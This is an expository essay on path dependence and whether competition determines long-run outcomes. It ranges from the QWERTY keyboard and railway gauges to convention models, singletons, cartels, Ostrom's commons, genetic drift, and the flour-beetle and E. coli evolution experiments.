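The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the gains were not comparable, because the researchers measured them differently. They compared each Dvorak typist's first test with the last, but for QWERTY they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the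 measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also found a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

They put more trust in a test from the 1950s by Earle Strong, which the US government commissioned before deciding whether to switch keyboards. Ten typists trained on Dvorak's keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to get back to their old speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. The test was small, and it helps an employer decide whether to retrain experienced staff but does not show which keyboard a beginner should learn.

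Other measurements suggest that Dvorak's keyboard has a small advantage. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards, and they were 4% faster on Dvorak's. Puffert cites Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, who estimated the advantage at about 10%.

If the 4% gain holds for ordinary text and retraining takes 100 hours, a typist saves just under 4 hours in every 100 and needs to type for about 2,600 hours to recover the retraining time. That is about fifteen months for a full-time typist and seven years for somebody who types for an hour a day, much longer than ten days. This explains why few people retrain even now that anyone can change a computer's layout without buying a new machine.

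Liebowitz and Margolis were less successful against David's account of how QWERTY won. Popular histories credited an 1888 contest in Cincinnati, which Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won on a Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many other contests, and of an 1889 demonstration at which Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a machine with a different layout. So both McGurrin and QWERTY had real competition. But as Puffert points out, David's argument depended on typing lessons, not on a single contest. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that makers of other machines could have offered their own lessons, but did not show that any did so in the years that mattered.

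A newer objection disputes the claim that the QWERTY layout itself was an accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that Sholes placed the keys so that neighbouring typebars carried letters that seldom occur together. By their count, typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, would have made neighbouring bars strike one after the other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine.

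This is good evidence that QWERTY suited the first typewriters. Galbraith and Kay also infer that Sholes kept the principle as a trade secret. That is more speculative, since the hundreds of letters they read hardly mention the layout. Either way, a good reason for the original choice does not count against lock-in. Typewriters that could jam in that way disappeared long ago, but the layout that prevented the jams is still in use.

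### Three degrees of path dependence

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis broadened their attack by distinguishing three degrees of path dependence, according to how much harm it does:

- First-degree: early events decide the outcome, but it is no less efficient than the alternatives. An island where everyone drives on the left is as well off as one where everyone drives on the right.
- Second-degree: the outcome is worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this in time, or changing it now would cost more than it is worth.
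- Third-degree: the outcome is worse, and people could have avoided or corrected it at a profit with what they knew, but did not.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only third-degree path dependence would show that a market had failed, and that nobody had found a convincing case of it. On their evidence, QWERTY is not such a case, because switching to another keyboard layout is not clearly worthwhile.

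David (2000) answered in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that the challenge is unfair. In a third-degree case, everybody could gain from a change even after paying the costs of organising it. Rational people would already have made that change, so the definition excludes almost every case that could last long enough to study. David also objected to ignoring the cost of switching. If a society keeps a bad arrangement because replacing it is too expensive, the early events may have caused that expense, and another path might have avoided it.

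One case may meet even the strict definition. British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But mines and other companies owned many of the wagons, and the law entitled these owners to compensation if a railway refused to carry their wagons. A railway would also have saved little until it had replaced a large share of the old wagons. The change came only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. Puffert is not certain that this counts as third-degree, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the law sooner.

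The three degrees sort outcomes by how much people lose from them, but a forecaster needs to know whether the final conditions are enough to predict the outcome. For example, nobody could work out the most common railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails, from the needs of modern trains. More than half of the world's railway routes use it because George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway with that gauge before he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. A rival team for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. According to Puffert, many engineers today would choose a wider gauge if they could start again, but they do not think the benefit would justify rebuilding.

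Competition cannot be relied on to choose between nearly equal options, which leaves more room for early events to decide the outcome. QWERTY's survival would be a serious failure of competition if Dvorak's layout were 40% faster. If the difference is only 4%, QWERTY does little harm, but the merits of the keyboards still don't explain why it survived.

### Leaving a convention by mistake

In Arthur's model, adopters never change their minds or make mistakes. Real people do both, and if enough of them make the same mistake at once, everyone else can end up making it too. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob worked out the consequences in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), as did Peyton Young in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993).

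Suppose, for example, that 20 players choose between an old convention and a new one in each period, and each player deals with everyone else. When two players meet, they receive 2 each if both use the old convention, 3 each if both use the new one, and nothing if they don't match. If a share s of the population uses the new convention, its users average 3s and users of the old one average 2(1 − s). The new convention does at least as well once s reaches 40%, or 8 of the 20 players.

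Suppose the players look at what everyone did last period and choose whichever convention would have earned them the most, picking the new one if there is a tie. If everyone starts with the old convention, everyone keeps it, although all would be better off with the new one. Now suppose each player independently picks the wrong convention 5% of the time. Usually one or two players make this mistake, earn nothing, and go back. But if 8 or more make it in the same period, the new convention becomes the better choice, and the whole population moves to it.

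The probability of exactly k errors among n players with error rate e is:

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × e<sup>k</sup> × (1 − e)<sup>n − k</sup>

With n = 20 and e = 0.05, the probability of 8 or more errors is about 0.0000029, so the switch happens about once every 350,000 periods.

Mistakes can also undo the change, but less easily. The players abandon the new convention only when fewer than 8 of them use it, which takes 13 errors at once and happens about once in 1.5 trillion periods. In the long run, the population uses the old convention for only about one period in four million. This share is the same whichever convention came first, so mistakes turn a path-dependent process into an ergodic one.

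Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and Young proved general results of this kind. As errors become rarer, the population spends almost all of its time at the convention that is hardest to leave by mistake, which need not be the one with the highest payoff. If the old convention gave a payoff of 2 regardless of the other player's choice, the new one would be worth choosing only when at least two thirds of the population used it. It would take 14 errors to adopt the new convention and only 7 to abandon it, so the players would spend most of their time with the old one, even though it is worse.

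The wait depends heavily on the size of the population. With 100 players and the original payoffs, the threshold is still 40%, so reaching it takes 40 errors in the same period. At an error rate of 5%, that happens about once in 10<sup>25</sup> periods. If a period lasted one second, the average wait would be tens of millions of times the age of the universe.

The wait also depends on the error rate. If the 20 players in the smaller population make mistakes 10% of the time instead of 5%, they wait about 2,400 periods instead of 350,000. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. An order that reaches everyone at once can change a whole population's behavior in a day, even where separate mistakes never would, as when Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967.

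### Who deals with whom

Later in 1993, Glenn Ellison showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that the wait can be far shorter if people deal only with their neighbours. In a ring of 100 players, each deals only with the two beside them. Someone with one neighbour on each convention gets 3 from following the new one and 2 from following the old one, so one neighbour is enough to make the new convention worthwhile.

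If two neighbours make the mistake in the same period, each gives the other a reason to keep using the new convention. The players on either side of the pair then each have one neighbour who uses it, so they adopt it in the next period. Without further errors, the new convention spreads by two players each period and covers the ring in 49 periods. At an error rate of 5%, some pair of neighbours makes the mistake in the same period about once every five periods.

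Local interaction helps only if the new convention can survive at the edge of a small group. Puffert describes research on farmers who control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals. Spray drifting from neighbours' fields kills the predators, so a farmer may need all the surrounding farms to change too. A few pioneers in one corner of a district cannot start a change that spreads, even though each farmer is affected only by those nearby.

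QWERTY was closer to the case in which everyone deals with everyone, since a typist might end up in any office in the country. If a few offices had changed their keyboards, they would have had trouble finding staff.

Players in the ring and in the mixed population of 100 have the same payoffs and make mistakes equally often, and in both cases the long-run forecast is that the new convention will prevail. In the ring, this happens after some dozens of periods. In the mixed population, the forecast is also correct, but the change takes too long to matter, so whichever convention came first is the better bet for next year and even for the next million years.

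## The view that competitors can agree to stop competing

In the mixed population of 100, the players were stuck with a worse convention because each chose separately. If they could meet and decide together, they could all switch the next day. Another view of long-run outcomes builds on this idea and holds that selection constrains only those who cannot coordinate. On this view, people who see where competition is taking them can agree to stop, and the outcome then depends on what they want.

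Agreeing to stop competing is harder than agreeing on a convention. Once everyone drives on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left. But if two countries agree not to build a new weapon, each can gain an advantage by building it in secret, so they need some way to enforce the agreement.

### A single authority

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a very powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

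In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom explained why he thought nothing less would be enough. He imagined a population in which some agents have hobbies and conscious experiences, while others only work and copy themselves. If the second type multiplies faster, people who value the first could try to prevent the second from arising, but Bostrom doubted this would work. Error-correcting codes could eliminate copying mistakes, but agents also change as they learn, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. He preferred to change what the environment rewards, for example by taxing the second type and subsidising the first.

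A single country that does this falls behind. Suppose the policy cuts its growth from 3% a year to 2%, while an equally large rival continues to grow at 3%. By the odds formula, the country's share of their combined output falls from half to 1% in about 470 years. Selection among countries has then replaced selection among individuals. A singleton would lose as much growth, but its share of output wouldn't shrink because it would have no rivals.

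### The spread of farming

Competition has already changed human life in ways that nobody planned. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

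Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so most people would probably not have chosen the change to farming. Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody decided on it, and nobody could have organised a worldwide decision with Stone Age technology.

In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi claims only that his account of the shift to farming is plausible, since nobody left a written explanation of why they became farmers. He also allows that farming might have been the better life, in which case competition happened to produce something people would have chosen anyway.

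Assadi calls a future of this kind "evolutionary", meaning that competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He argues that any of three conditions could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. If nothing else could prevent it, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

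Someone who puts these probabilities at 60%, 70% and 80% should think an evolutionary future at least 34% likely. But the formula assumes that competition decides the outcome unless someone stops it. Railway gauges and keyboards show that early events can also decide the outcome, even when there is no agreement and no government to enforce one.

### How likely are the three conditions?

No state has ever ruled the whole world. Bostrom still thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, because political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nation states and international organisations. Assadi describes the same trend, but points out that many entities have competed throughout human history and the history of life. The trend towards fewer and larger units could also stop at three or four.

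A world government could come about by conquest if one economy grew much faster than the rest. According to Assadi, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from 15% to, say, 95%. That last figure seems too high, because the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose by a factor of about 17, and the same increase would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Nuclear weapons might also let a much poorer country resist conquest, and conquest has become rarer since 1945. Governments could instead hand over power voluntarily, but the global organisations they have created so far generally cannot use force against a state that defies them.

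Independent powers can sometimes coordinate without a common government. Assadi's examples include the international campaign to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For harder cases he draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, both think the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 10 from fighting. The first can expect 50 from a war and the second 30. Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting.

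States may still fail to agree. Each has reason to exaggerate its strength, and may be unable to prove its real strength without revealing military secrets. Even if they agree on each side's odds of winning, the territory one state receives may make it strong enough to demand the rest later. States could deposit money that they would lose if they broke the agreement. Some writers hope AI systems could enforce treaties, but both sides would have to trust the system.

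Verifying that competitors are keeping an agreement can be hard. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked correct but could give false results. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons that it had kept.

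A group with a defensive advantage doesn't need to trust its competitors. The sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farmers until people had ships that could reach them. But defences protect only what a group already holds. Bostrom points out that a group can lose by dying out, or by surviving while its share of the world's resources shrinks towards nothing. Even if islanders had perfect defences and kept their way of life, their competitors could still take every other island.

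### How bodies and genomes limit competition

Every animal depends on cells that do not multiply as fast as they could. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, list five ways in which a body's cells cooperate: they limit their own division, die when the body no longer needs them, specialise, share resources and maintain their common surroundings. In cancer, this cooperation breaks down. Aktipis and colleagues call this cheating, meaning only that a cell gains by breaking a shared rule.

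Bodies have several overlapping defences against cancer. When a cell starts dividing at the wrong time, mechanisms inside it can stop it from dividing again or make it destroy itself. These defences are imperfect. In more than 9,000 post-mortems, researchers found cancer in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds.

Larger groups of cells are not necessarily harder to control. Whales and elephants have many more cells than mice, and any of those cells could become cancerous, but these large animals get less cancer than their size and lifespan would suggest. A likely reason is that they have evolved stronger defences. Naked mole-rats, the species that Alexander described in advance, do even better. Aktipis and colleagues report more than 380 post-mortems that found no malignant tumour, though researchers have since found a few cases.

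Cells in a body are also unusually likely to cooperate because they all descend from a single cell and so have almost identical genes. A skin cell that stops dividing still helps copies of its genes reach the next generation through the animal's eggs or sperm. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* tested this reasoning in *Neurospora*, a fungus whose separate individuals can fuse. When the fusing individuals were not close relatives, selection favoured cheats and cooperation broke down.

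A gene can spread at the expense of other genes in the same animal. Some mouse genes, for example, get into more than half of a carrier's successful sperm. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued that the rest of the genome would usually suppress such selfish genes, because a selfish gene harms most of the other genes, and a mutation in any of them that silences it can therefore spread. Leigh called this the "parliament of genes".

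Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled the conflict. In their model, a selfish gene distorts some trait of the animal in order to get into a share (1 + t)/2 of a carrier's offspring instead of the usual half. The distortion reduces the number of offspring by a fraction c. The gene spreads if:

t(1 − c) > c

If t is 0.5 and c is 0.2, the gene reaches 75% of offspring and spreads, because t(1 − c) is 0.4, which is greater than c. A suppressor can then spread if it harms the animal less than the distortion does. A suppressor that does 5% harm would therefore eliminate this gene, but it would not spread against a gene that did only 3% harm, so minor cheating may persist.

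Wild fruit flies have similar defences against a different kind of selfish gene. A chromosome called *Segregation Distorter* kills sperm that carry a certain target sequence. A strong version can end up in all of a male's offspring, but fewer than 10% of the relevant chromosomes in each wild population are of this type. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, crossed a strong version into 90 strains from North Carolina. In 74 of the 88 strains that carried the target, more than a tenth of the offspring did not inherit the chromosome. The study's summary says that 52 of the 90 strains had suppressors, but suppressors are common by either count.

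One of these suppressors roughly doubled the offspring of males carrying the selfish chromosome, from 104 to 225. It could therefore spread because it benefited its own carriers, without selection for the good of the population. But suppression does not always succeed. According to *Ancient gene drives*, some selfish genes may have persisted for hundreds of thousands of years.

### How long cartels last

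Rival firms have no shared genes to keep them cooperating. When they form a cartel, they agree to keep prices high, but each can then profit by secretly charging a little less.

Suppose n firms share a yearly profit of Π. A firm that undercuts the others takes almost all of Π for one year, after which the cartel collapses and nobody makes any extra profit. If each firm values next year's profit at δ times this year's, it does better by staying loyal when:

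(Π/n) × (1 + δ + δ<sup>2</sup> + …) ≥ Π

This simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With three firms, δ must be at least 0.67, and with ten, at least 0.9. A cartel is therefore easier to sustain if it has few members and they are patient.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, but many others lasted between five and ten years, and some lasted for decades. Following George Stigler, many economists had expected cheating to destroy cartels quickly. Cheating did end some of them, but the most frequent causes of breakup were the entry of new firms and the members' failure to agree on new terms when conditions changed. Entry becomes more likely with time because high prices give outsiders a reason to build their own factories.

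In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. About a third had a scheme for compensating members when sales differed from the agreed shares, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, but retaliation may not be the cause, since cheating could lead to both.

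The duration figures come mostly from discovered cartels, and undiscovered ones may differ. Governments also try to break cartels up. In the sample of 81, a cartel's risk of ending from any cause rose significantly after 1995, when authorities began to pursue international cartels more actively. Agreements that members can make openly and enforce in court might last much longer.

### Ostrom's conditions for lasting agreements

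Some groups that share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation system have kept agreements for centuries. Each user gains by taking more, and if everyone does, they ruin the resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared successes and failures in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She found that the lasting arrangements tended to have the following features:

- Clear boundaries around the resource and the group entitled to use it.
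- Rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute.
- A say in changing the rules for most of the people who live under them.
- Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- Cheap, local ways to settle disputes.
- Freedom from governments that would overrule the users' right to organise.
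- In larger systems, small groups nested within larger ones.

Assadi describes one of her cases, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers monitored the system themselves, which was fairly easy because anyone who took someone else's place was likely to meet the person whose turn it was.

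In 1483 the Swiss village of Törbel set up an association to regulate its summer pastures. A 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check compliance. Outsiders who bought land in the village did not gain grazing rights with it.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such arrangements in 2010 and found good support for Ostrom's list. But her own cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, each within a single country. Törbel could exclude newcomers partly because a wider legal order recognised its right to do so, and there is no such order above the world's most powerful states.

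### Does selection move up a level?

The main objection to this view is that an agreement among some competitors turns them into one larger competitor. Selection then acts on the group, which has to compete with outsiders while also dealing with cheats and its own decay. Even if every member of a cartel keeps its word, the cartel may lose its customers to a firm that never joined, and it can't count on the cooperation of firms that don't want an agreement.

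An agreement that covered everyone would leave no outsiders to compete with its members, which is why Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could control evolution. The economist Robin Hanson suspects that even a world government could decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that software and legal systems become harder to change as they age, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall.

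Hanson's examples do not show that decay would bring back competition. Companies abandon old software because they can write something better, and neighbours can take over a weak empire's land. Bostrom notes that a singleton would have no neighbours to invade it, overtake it or show its people a better way to live. A singleton might therefore decay for a very long time without falling.

Defenders of the view that competitors can coordinate reply that some large groups have controlled cheating for far longer than any empire has existed. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, and multicellular animals have existed for at least several hundred million years. *Cancer: an emergent property of disturbed resource-rich environments?* puts their origin at about a billion years ago and suggests that cancer appeared almost immediately after. If so, animals have survived despite cheating by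 their own cells for nearly their whole history.

Animal bodies show that policing can work on an enormous scale, but they still compete with one another. Each body eventually dies, and most tumours die with it. The next generation starts again from single cells, and animals with weak defences against cancer tend to leave fewer offspring. Competition among bodies therefore keeps the policing within them effective. A singleton would have to maintain its policing without such competition, and it could not discard its mistakes by starting again from a single cell.

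Törbel is a better precedent in one respect, because a single association lasted for centuries and its members could revise the rules. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it, so that they could learn from one another's failures. The singleton would then have to let them differ enough to be worth comparing, while preventing any from becoming strong enough to challenge it.

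## How often the fitter type wins: chance and repeated experiments

Biologists can run the same contest many times to measure how much the outcome depends on competition and how much on early events. If the fitter type wins every time, fitness is enough to predict the winner, but if the winner varies, something else also matters.

A type that multiplies 1% faster than its rivals can still die out by chance. If it starts as one individual in a population of 1,000, that individual may die before it reproduces. The odds formula leaves out this possibility, so it predicts that the type always takes over, even from a starting share of 1 in 1,000.

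### The odds for a single newcomer

The French mathematician Gustave Malécot and the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how often a single newcomer reaches fixation, meaning that its type replaces all the others. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, describe it as the formula on which geneticists have relied for decades. For haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, its simplest form is:

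P = (1 − e<sup>−2s</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−2Ns</sup>)

P is the probability of fixation, and e is the constant 2.718... N is the number of individuals in the population, which stays the same from one generation to the next. The newcomer's advantage is s, so s = 0.01 means it leaves 1% more offspring on average than the others. For a neutral variant, which has no advantage or disadvantage, P is 1/N, because each individual has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole future population.

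With s = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the top of the fraction is 0.0198 and the bottom is almost exactly 1, so P is about 2%. A neutral variant would have a chance of 0.1%. With the advantage, the newcomer is about twenty times as likely to take over, but it still disappears about 98 times out of 100.

Most of these losses happen within a few generations. In a population of constant size, individuals leave one surviving offspring on average, but some leave several and others none. If the numbers vary purely by chance, an ordinary individual has a 36.8% probability of leaving none (e<sup>−1</sup>). For an individual with a 1% advantage, the probability is 36.4% (e<sup>−1.01</sup>), so the advantage hardly helps when the risk of loss is greatest.

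The figure of 2% follows from an equation that Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane used, and that James and Jain (2016) extend in *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*. In a large population, a newcomer's line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring die out, which gives:

1 − P = e<sup>−(1 + s)P</sup>

Taking logarithms of both sides gives −ln(1 − P) = (1 + s)P. When P is small, the left side is close to P + P<sup>2</sup>/2, so P/2 is approximately s, and P is approximately 2s. An advantage of 1% therefore gives about a 2% chance.

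The fitter type's chance of taking over rises quickly with its number of copies, because each copy has its own 2% chance of founding a lasting line. In the population of 1,000, the chance is 50% with 35 copies and 95% with 150. From then on, the odds formula works well.

### When an advantage is too small to matter

Now suppose s = 0.001 and N = 100. The formula gives a chance of 1.1%, compared with 1% for a neutral variant, so the fitter type wins hardly more often than it would by luck alone. In a population of 10,000, the same variant would have a 0.2% chance, twenty times the neutral figure of 0.01%.

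As a rule, selection is weak when s is below about 1/N, and the outcome then depends mostly on drift. Joshi and colleagues point out that the relevant N is usually smaller than the number of individuals. If only a few individuals do most of the breeding, a population of 1,000 may drift as much as an ideal population of 100. A newcomer with a 1% advantage then has about a 0.23% chance of taking over, instead of the 2% it would have in an ideal population of 1,000.

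The geneticist Tomoko Ohta, a colleague of Kimura's, saw in the 1970s that the rule also applies to harmful mutations. If s is −0.001, a mutation has a 0.9% chance of taking over a population of 100, nearly the same as a neutral mutation, but only about a 1 in 240 billion chance in a population of 10,000. Ohta's nearly neutral theory holds that many mutations are slightly harmful, and that small populations accumulate mutations that selection would remove from large ones.

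Michael Lynch, one of Joshi's co-authors, argued that drift also limits how far selection can improve a trait. For example, a bacterium that copies its DNA more accurately passes fewer harmful mutations to its offspring. But as copying gets better, each further improvement adds less to fitness. Once the next one would add less than about 1/N, selection can no longer reliably favour it, and copying stops improving. Lynch called this limit the drift barrier.

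The theory predicts that larger populations have lower rates of harmful mutation. According to James and Jain, data from organisms with widely different population sizes show this pattern. In their own model, a tenfold larger population lowers the barrier tenfold, or a hundredfold if each mutation does very little harm. The pattern alone does not prove the theory, since bacteria and mammals differ in many ways besides population size.

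Alchian's firms could fall short of the best possible practice because nobody had tried it. At a drift barrier, better variants may keep appearing, but their advantage is too small for them to spread reliably.

Kimura's formula also assumes that a new variant does not change the size of the population. Joshi and colleagues modelled variants that do, such as microbes that release a substance making food available to all their neighbours. If the population grows while the variant is still rare, the variant is less likely to die out by chance, so it can take over much more often than the formula predicts. This effect disappears in very small or very large populations.

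### Repeated attempts

A type that fails to take over 98 times out of 100 can still be very likely to do so in the long run, because mutation may produce it repeatedly and it only has to succeed once. With a 2% chance each time, it has an even chance of having taken over after 35 separate appearances and a 95% chance after 150.

How long this takes depends on the size of the population. Suppose each individual has a one-in-a-million chance of being born with the mutation. In a population of 1,000, a new copy appears about once every 1,000 generations, and one in fifty succeeds, so the average wait for a success is about 50,000 generations. In a population of a million, a copy appears about once every generation, and the average wait is about 50 generations. The forecast is that the better type will prevail in both populations, but in the small one the environment may well change before it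 does.

The calculation assumes that the same variant can arise repeatedly and that no fitter variant is spreading at the time. But some events may not repeat. The merger that gave animal cells their mitochondria apparently succeeded only once, and nobody knows how many similar mergers failed.

### How long luck can last

Luck can also make a type look fitter than it is. Alchian illustrated this with a game he took from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair keeps playing until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead.

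Half of the million pairs finish after two tosses. But Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if players left their places to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand. The probability that a pair is still playing after n tosses is about √(2/(πn)). Ten years is about 105 million tosses, which leaves about 78 pairs, and a thousand years leaves about 8. Alchian's figures are a little high, but this does not affect his argument.

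After a century, about 25 pairs remain. In each, one player has been ahead for a hundred years without any skill. The leader is about 40,000 tosses ahead on average, and losing such a lead takes a very long run of bad luck, so about 71% of these pairs will last another century. Similarly, even if old firms are more likely than new ones to survive the next decade, they need not be better run. They may have built up reserves while they were lucky.

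Alchian concluded that we can't infer skill from a firm's surviving 100 years unless we know how many firms started out and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. He added that there might even be fewer old firms than luck alone would produce. The game shows that a firm could survive that long by pure luck, but not that real firms do. Separating luck from fitness requires starting the same contest many times.

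### Flour beetles

Thomas Park, an ecologist at the University of Chicago, did this with two closely related flour beetles, *Tribolium confusum* and *Tribolium castaneum*. In an experiment he published in 1954, he put equal numbers of both species into containers of flour and yeast, which served as both food and home. Every 30 days, for up to five years, his team sieved the flour, counted the beetles and put them in a fresh mixture.

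One species died out in every mixed container. Griesemer (1988), in *Causal Explanation in Laboratory Ecology*, gives the share of contests that each species won in six climates, along with the average population of each species when Park kept it alone:

| Climate | *confusum* wins | *castaneum* wins | *confusum* alone | *castaneum* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, wet | 0% | 100% | 41 | 38 |
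| Hot, dry | 90% | 10% | 24 | 10 |
| Temperate, wet | 14% | 86% | 33 | 50 |
| Temperate, dry | 87% | 13% | 30 | 19 |
| Cold, wet | 71% | 29% | 28 | 45 |
| Cold, dry | 100% | 0% | 26 | 3 |

The hot, wet climate and the cold, dry climate each had one species that won every time. The cold, dry result is weaker evidence about competition, because *castaneum* could not sustain itself there even without a rival. In the other four climates, one species usually won, but the other won 10% to 29% of the time from the same starting conditions.

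A species' performance alone did not reliably predict how it would do in competition. In the cold, wet climate, *castaneum* had much the larger population when alone but lost 71% of its contests. The beetles eat each other's eggs and pupae, and Park could not observe how the species affected each other while he kept them apart. Measuring two types separately avoids a circular definition of fitness, but it can give the wrong answer if the types interfere with each other.

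The geneticist Michael Lerner suggested that the mixed results came from differences between the beetles that started each container, not from luck during the contest. Each container began with a small sample of beetles, and some samples might have had better genes for competing. If so, the fitter population may have won each time, but Park could not tell which one it was.

Later evidence counts against this explanation. Griesemer describes experiments from 1976 in which large founding groups also produced mixed results, even though their genes should vary less from sample to sample. The review *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* reports that populations that had won earlier contests were no more likely to win later ones. Luck in individual births and deaths is therefore the better explanation.

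How much luck matters depends on how close the contest is. Johnson, Dallas and Hastings (2024), in *Determinism vs. stochasticity in competitive flour beetle communities*, raised more than 750 cultures of two flour beetle species for one generation each, with different starting numbers. They estimated how many eggs each species lays and eats, and used these rates to simulate longer contests. They estimated that a few beetles of either species, added to an established population of the other, would decline by roughly 30% a generation. Each species therefore has the advantage when it is common, an example of frequency dependence.

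The winner in their simulations thus depends on the starting numbers. A version of the model without chance predicted the winner correctly 94% of the time across a wide range of starting numbers. Most of its errors came from starts near the dividing line, where each species won about half the time. Equal starting numbers may have been near that line in the four climates where Park saw mixed results. In a different experiment by Park, under conditions that favoured *castaneum*, *confusum* won only occasionally, and only with a very large head start.

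Park could much more reliably predict that one species would eliminate the other than which species would survive. Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues (2003) recount in *Park's Tribolium competition experiments* that one species died out in 24 of the 25 mixed cultures in his last experiment, while both were still alive after 960 days in the remaining culture. Edmunds and colleagues suggest that the two species in that culture had settled into a stable cycle, whereas Johnson and colleagues think that one was probably dying out slowly.

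### Chance, contingency and necessity

In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) use three terms that help to sort such results:

- Chance: the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.
- Contingency: the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the starting point or on later events along the way. This is another name for path dependence.
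- Necessity: the outcome is the same in every run, wherever the run starts.

An experiment needs several runs from each of several starting points to distinguish chance from contingency, meaning dependence on the starting point. Many runs from one starting point can reveal chance, but they cannot show whether a different start would have changed the odds. With only one run from each starting point, either chance or contingency could explain different outcomes.

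Among the beetles, chance caused the mixed results from identical starts, and the effect of the starting numbers is a form of contingency. The elimination of one species was close to necessary.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, his laboratory moved a small part of each population into a fresh flask with a limited supply of glucose. It also froze samples at regular intervals, so researchers could later revive bacteria from any stage of the experiment.

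All twelve populations became much better at growing in these flasks, so a forecast of faster growth on glucose would have been correct for every one. After 50,000 generations, they grew about 70% faster on average than their ancestor when the two competed directly.

The flasks also contained about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces this to a recipe from 1950. The bacteria needed only a tiny amount of citrate to help them take up iron, but the larger dose made penicillin work better in the experiments the recipe was written for. Later laboratories kept the recipe even when they did not use penicillin.

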